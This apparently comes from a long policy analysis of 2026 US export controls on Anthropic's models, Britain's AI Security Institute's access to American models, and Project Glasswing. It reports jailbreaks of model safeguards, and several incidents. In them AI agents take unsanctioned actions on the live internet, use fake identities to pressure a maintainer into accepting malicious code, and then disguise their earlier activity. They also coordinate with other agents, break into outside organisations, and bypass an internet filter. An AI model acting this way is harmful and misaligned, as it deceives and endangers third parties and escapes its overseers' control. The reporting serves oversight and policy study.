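Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had sought limits on the military's use of its models. In March the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even so, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

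On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software. American and British officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch. CEPA, a think tank, describes it as "reviewed and cleared by the government", but under the voluntary arrangements nobody in government had the authority to clear it or refuse to.

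Then security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the model, which means wording requests so that they get past its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24-hour scramble that followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding, and on Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter.

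The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and immediately required Anthropic to have a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to any foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

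Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. The European Union was among those who lost out. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the offer lapsed within days.

European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that month, but they did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to RUSI. The European Commission said publicly that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. On 18 June a bipartisan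 group of House members demanded to know why the administration had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported on their letter for The Washington Post and noted that the government had still offered no official explanation.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens user requests and the model's output. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after his letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users around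 the world the next day.

Anthropic came out of the dispute with closer ties to the government. It promised to give American officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for testing, and to share threat reports before publishing them. Some of these commitments expanded existing work. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and DW reports that it had been asked to do so. Such requests are harder for developers to refuse after they have seen the effect of a government letter.

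### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown, export controls had never before been extended to AI models or to providing access to them.

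American export rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an Indian engineer at a Californian company opens a file of controlled designs, the law may treat the company as having exported the designs to India, even though the file stays in California. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it occurs only if the company releases technology or source code to a foreign person.

The rule fits a model's weights fairly well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so giving the weights to a foreign employee is much like letting them open the file of designs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, but points out that a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

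Ordinary users never receive the weights. When a lawyer in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and only the answer reaches Lyon, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has sent the model to France. If a French lawyer asks the same question while visiting New York, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule and argue that the answer releases the technology that produced it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

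The government's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival abroad can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model begins to look like a slow release of it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It would be strange to treat the copying of a model more strictly when it is similarly laborious.

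Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers could count as technology. The rules define the term to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify, and the user does receive those. This could justify controlling particular answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter didn't support this argument, since it imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and specified no dangerous outputs.

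The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it applied to schoolteachers in Canada. Lutnick cited a second provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That is a better match for a new AI model, but it doesn't settle whether access is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law fell short. (Legislators do sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that the government already has.)

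Some export lawyers side with the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that the rules have always covered intangible technology, and that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes there was an export to stop. The sceptics have the better case on the hosted service, which is what nearly all of Anthropic's users had.

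No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

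Lutnick had cited the risks as the reason for the withdrawal, so he did not concede any limit on his powers. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). A client should therefore assume that Commerce could send another such letter with as little warning.

### The security case and the charge of retaliation

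David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has given the fullest public version of the government's case, in remarks quoted by Rozenshtein. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls.

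Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was. By its account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order didn't deny foreign attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

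Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted this result. The closest thing to an independent check came from CAISI, whose researchers tried both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found them "extraordinarily strong", but this is weaker evidence than if CAISI had published the finding itself. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards on a model that another part of the Commerce Department had treated as a threat to national security.

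Officials had only about a day to decide, though, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. A jailbreak that reveals only minor flaws at first might reveal serious ones a few days later, so stopping the model while somebody checked was defensible. It is harder to explain why the restriction covered only foreigners. The licence requirement did nothing to stop an American criminal from using the same technique. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

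The charge of retaliation rests on plenty of circumstantial evidence. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

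The courts have dealt only with the earlier dispute over the supply-chain label. One court refused to suspend the label while the case continued, reasoning that the financial risk to a single company mattered less than the military's freedom to obtain AI during a conflict (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the government would probably fight the ruling.

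Her decision makes a vindictive motive in June easier to believe, but it concerned the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department wrote the June letter. Other facts suggest otherwise. Amazon, whose researchers raised the alarm, is a major investor in Anthropic. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI soon faced pressure too, over GPT-5.6. On balance, the government seems to have improvised rather than planned a punishment, though officials who already disliked Anthropic may have been easier to persuade.

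Rasser's criticism holds whatever the motive was. Even sound evidence needs a process for checking it, and in June the government acted on one company's claims about another company's product, with no sign that any third party had validated them. He calls this the very definition of capture, a term that usually describes an overseer serving the companies it oversees. Critics often warn that a statutory review agency would be vulnerable to capture, but Rasser replies that the United States already has this problem without such an agency.

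### What foreign clients could do about it

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a frontier model within hours, which has some value to a client. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, every foreign hospital and bank was protected from a dangerous tool and later got a better classifier, without paying for either.

A client needs a guarantor that stops dangerous models for everyone, including Americans who might attack the client, but export law works by nationality. In the first stage of the reopening, on 26 June, only American organisations got Mythos 5 back. If developers learn to verify their users' nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners from a model while Americans keep using it.

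An order that barred only foreigners might also last longer. Much of the pressure to lift the June controls came from inside the United States: the company that sued, the House members who demanded answers, and American security executives. Americans had lost access too, and many of these critics would have less reason to complain if they had kept it. Foreign customers do have some influence through the market. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. In the repeated game, this is part of *v*, the value of the clients' cooperation.

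A client's own testers would not have helped much, because they needed a licence too. Chatham House warns that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence about what models can do. A second opinion on the Amazon finding would have been most valuable in the two weeks after 12 June, when nobody outside the United States could test Fable 5 itself without an American licence. This is the case in the worked example where the guarantor controls the second tester's access.

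The US government also continued to influence access after the order ended. In announcing that the controls had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on when its international partners could have Mythos 5.

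## Britain's AI Security Institute and its access to American models

Britain was better placed than most of the clients that lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because it can test frontier models itself. A minister told the House of Lords that month that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But Britain has no legal right to the models. It lost early access to at least one new American model in September and reportedly regained early access in October, though neither British law nor the institute's skill had changed in between.

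### How the institute gets models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit. It has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star. CAISI, the American testing centre, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure appears to be a total rather than an annual budget, but even spread over ten years it would be nearly five times CAISI's. The gap in output looks smaller. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, while CEPA credits the British institute with evaluating more than 30 models, each of which can need several evaluations.

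The institute relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers, who supply models before release and often additional information or access. AISI has acknowledged receiving non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. If it had to wait for the public release, it would get each model in a form that was harder to test.

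Developers get free testing in return for access to their models. The Star reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's then-newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Government testers can also draw on national security information that developers don't have.

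Companies do not tell the institute how they trained their leading models, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Even Parliament has had trouble questioning it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his Commons committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply.

In April 2024, under the Biden administration, the institute and its American counterpart also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year they had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the British institute's list of publications. They still cooperate, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

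### What the institute has found

Much of the institute's work is breaking safeguards so that developers can fix them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found over a dozen flaws that could have helped someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI fixed all of them before the release, according to CEPA, so users in countries without their own testers also benefited.

Safeguards have become harder to break, but the institute's testers still found a way past those of every system they tested. They once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the science department (DSIT).

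In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The UK government then cited the tests in an open letter warning business leaders about AI-assisted attacks. Without the institute, ministers would have had to base that warning on Anthropic's claims or on what the US government chose to share.

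In late July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open access to the internet, and the developers' cyber filters were off. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour. They found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

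In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

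Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These shares are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from a single line of activity and agents could build on each other's work. The institute also mistakenly gave some agents a faulty prompt that led them to believe they could not solve the task within the rules, and it failed to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. Still, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

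OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. An agent trying to manipulate real people was new to the institute. The institute could also publish this finding about two American developers' models itself. In September it followed up with simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

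### Losing access and getting it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not received it for testing, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. In its announcement, Anthropic limited access to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the American government on wider access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed in a letter to Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

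Anthropic's reason is less certain because the company did not explain its decision publicly. The Financial Times's suggestion of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies came from unnamed British officials.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before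 UK AI Security Institute tests* that neither company would comment and that the White House did not reply.

A British official, again speaking anonymously, confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On the record, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with Washington and the companies. It is unclear from the reports when the White House made its request, so the request may or may not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks earlier. It is also unclear how new the policy was. Britain had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which fits the official's description only if American testers had gone first.

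The reversal also began as a newspaper report. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph wrote on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, and Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Asked about access to frontier systems, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the tests could go ahead. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

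Narayan's example doesn't show that the request had ended, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. A test of an OpenAI model is better evidence. OpenAI gave the institute an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

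### More money and harder tests

*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October. That is a third of the £360 million mentioned in May. The money can pay for testers and computing, but it doesn't give the institute a right to access models.

The same package tied Britain more closely to the developers. It included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, praising the laboratory. In September the chair of the Commons science committee had complained of a "clear conflict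 of interest", because Clifford was also staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A government that depends on a company for models, credits and expertise has more to lose by offending it. However, none of this shows that the institute has been lenient with Anthropic, and its August report suggests the opposite.

The November tests used Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. A model started with no login details and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division. The institute's earlier tests had contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route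 to the password when it reviewed the design. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would recover it.

The institute published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists substantial caveats. The models had no safeguards and faced no human defenders, and one of Windows's main protections was off. A badly configured router also let them reach the protected internal services without first breaking into the network's external machines.

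Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations without human help. The NCSC advised organisations to patch exposed systems within hours and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh expects open-weight models to have the same abilities during 2027, and neither the British nor the American government could withdraw those models once they were released.

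These tests show that early access is useful but brings little control. The institute could examine GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already built the network. But OpenAI did not need British permission to release the model, and did so in mid-November, within days of the tests. The public warning came about two weeks after the release, though officials may have used the results privately before then.

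### Putting access into law

Ministers have so far declined to give the institute a right to obtain models. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In his speech of 12 October 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The plans he described include amending a cyber security bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

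Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the essential services that suffer them. A backbench bill introduced in September takes a different and much stricter approach and would ban superintelligent AI (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models.

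Parliament could make British testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would work best against a developer that wanted to avoid the tests but needed British customers. It would be less effective against a conflicting White House request, because Washington matters more to an American company. It would do almost nothing against an export order like the one in June, because such an order cuts off both British testers and customers.

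### Skill or favour

Britain may have regained access because it was too useful to exclude. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the United States loses some of the best testing available to it whenever it excludes Britain, at a time when its officials are worried about AI-assisted hacking. In the repeated game, the client's skill raises *v*, the value of its cooperation to the guarantor.

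The timing does not fit this explanation well. The institute was about as skilled on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without it, as it was on 11 October. Its skill did not exempt it from a rule that excluded everyone outside the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The extra £120 million came after the reversal, so it could have helped only if ministers had already promised it privately. As recently as August, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, called its partnership with the American government "very robust" in an article for CEPA.

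American officials may have underestimated the institute and changed their minds once they saw what they would lose. They had little time to learn this, since only seventeen days passed between the reports of the request and of its reversal, but British ministers could have made the case to them directly. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. Politico described the request as being for American agencies to go first, so if they had finished with the models by October, Britain's turn would have come anyway. The Telegraph's report of a reversal counts against this, but nobody in the administration has publicly confirmed the reversal.

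The July incident might also have made American officials nervous about the institute's security, but Politico's source gave a different reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar failures.

On this evidence, access was a favour, granted partly because of Britain's skill. That skill may have shortened Britain's exclusion, but it gave Britain no way to prevent it, just as wartime collaboration gave it no way to stop the United States from ending nuclear cooperation in 1946. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute goes further, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. He calls any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

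Comparing Britain with other allies would be the best way to tell whether the alliance or the institute's skill better explains its access. Australia is also in the Five Eyes intelligence network but opened its own AI security centre only in 2026. If American developers gave Australia new models as early as Britain got them, the alliance would explain access better, while skill would look more important if only Britain got them. It would also help to know whether the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra alongside the American agencies or only after they had finished with it.

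Records of the talks before 11 October would show what Britain offered in return for access. An offer of test results or staff for joint evaluations would suggest that the Americans wanted British expertise, while concessions on an unrelated matter would suggest that they were using access as leverage. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, has already suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

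Even those records might not show how secure the access is. That would become clear only if the two governments fell out over something else, or if the institute published a finding that embarrassed Washington. If British testers kept getting new models during such a dispute, that would be good evidence that excluding them had become too damaging. Until then, it will be informative to see whether the institute gets to test Anthropic's next restricted model, because the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show only that OpenAI is sharing its models again.

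## A developer as guarantor

British testers saw Mythos Preview in April 2026 because Anthropic chose to show it to them. Anthropic also chose which organisations could use the model to repair their software before attackers had anything like it. The company had no legal mandate to decide this, yet for several months foreign banks and governments had to persuade it that their systems deserved early protection.

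### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview could find software flaws that the software's makers had missed, and write code to exploit them. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it started Project Glasswing to give the owners of important software time to fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

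A repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, so Anthropic could do the most good by starting with the makers of widely used software. It kept to this approach on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also looked for organisations in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and required newcomers to meet its security standards. A regional bank whose in-house code nobody else uses would rank low under this approach, however badly it needed help.

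Partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Maintainers repaired flaws much more slowly than the model found them. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. The patch rate was lower across all severities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes 97 known patches for 1,596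 reported flaws, or about 6%.

Maintainers usually have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, so some of this delay is normal, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. In the meantime, everyone who runs the affected software depends on Anthropic and the maintainers to keep the details of up to 455 serious flaws secret.

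The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is reasonable, but it meant that outsiders couldn't check the headline count. The British institute's tests do support the claim that the model was unusually capable, although they measured its skill at simulated attacks on networks, not at finding flaws in code.

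### The queue for access

By 20 April, JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as having access to Mythos. Senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European institution that had it, according to Reuters' *Deutsche Bank CEO says 'everyone' trying to access Anthropic's Mythos*. On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for Britain and northern Europe, had said British banks would get the model "in the next week" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026)). Unnamed sources then told Reuters that other European banks would have it soon (Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026)).

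On 29 April Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, complained that without access to Mythos, banks could not test which of their flaws it would find. He urged European governments to approach Anthropic, "or rather the United States" (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). The bank's president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all relevant institutions to have the technology so that it did not distort competition (The Next Web, *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*). By early May the EU was talking to Anthropic about testing its banks and companies (The Star, *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*, 2026). At the end of the month, Commission officials were preparing to ask for access in person in San Francisco (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

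On 14 July, nearly three months after White's remark, British banks were still reported to lack access to Mythos. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, reports that a government adviser saw this as a reason for Britain to build its own AI. The American export order had taken effect and ended by then, so Anthropic may not have caused the whole delay. India apparently had better access. In The Indian Express's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an unnamed official said that Anthropic had extended the programme to Indian organisations. Several government cybersecurity agencies had reportedly received the model by early June.

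Some of those waiting for access thought Anthropic was right to be careful. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, wanted access but supported limiting it for now. Clients could also turn to OpenAI. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now runs its programme for governments, wrote to the European Commission and member states to offer support, according to Payment Expert (2026). A second supplier gives clients some bargaining power over Anthropic, but both companies are subject to the same government.

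That government was already influencing who got the model. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The White House was worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic said that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

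Anthropic's June expansion followed weeks of work with the US government and others, and was about twice the size of the one the White House had opposed. So the White House seems only to have delayed the expansion. Later that month, White House limits affected even the NSA, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

### Users whom Anthropic had not chosen

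A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where the model was. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but they were still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg published *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier.

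David Lindner, a security officer at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also assumed that China already had the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this break-in. His argument about the number of people with access is stronger. Every bank or ministry that joins the programme adds employees and contractors who could let someone else in. This weakest-link problem gives a careful developer a reason to admit few organisations, which could make it harder for foreign clients to join.

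### The case for trusting the developer

A developer has a model before anyone else does, and can change it or hold it back without waiting for a new law. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which left little time to legislate. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, supported the restriction on the day it was announced. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model.

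Anthropic may have been right to restrict its model's release, but relying on a developer to make that choice could still be a poor arrangement. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required the restriction and no government could have stopped a wide release. Europe could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The next developer with such a model might sell it to everyone or publish the weights. A client satisfied with Anthropic's decision in April could therefore infer little from it about what another developer would do.

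### How long clients waited to hear

Clients also need a developer to notice when its systems cause harm, and to tell them. In July OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside groups published full accounts on 26 August. One of those groups, the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

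On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, whose owners would have wanted to know the same day.

OpenAI reported two more incidents in September. In the first, its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). In the second, on 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes OpenAI's account,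 which was public within five days.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
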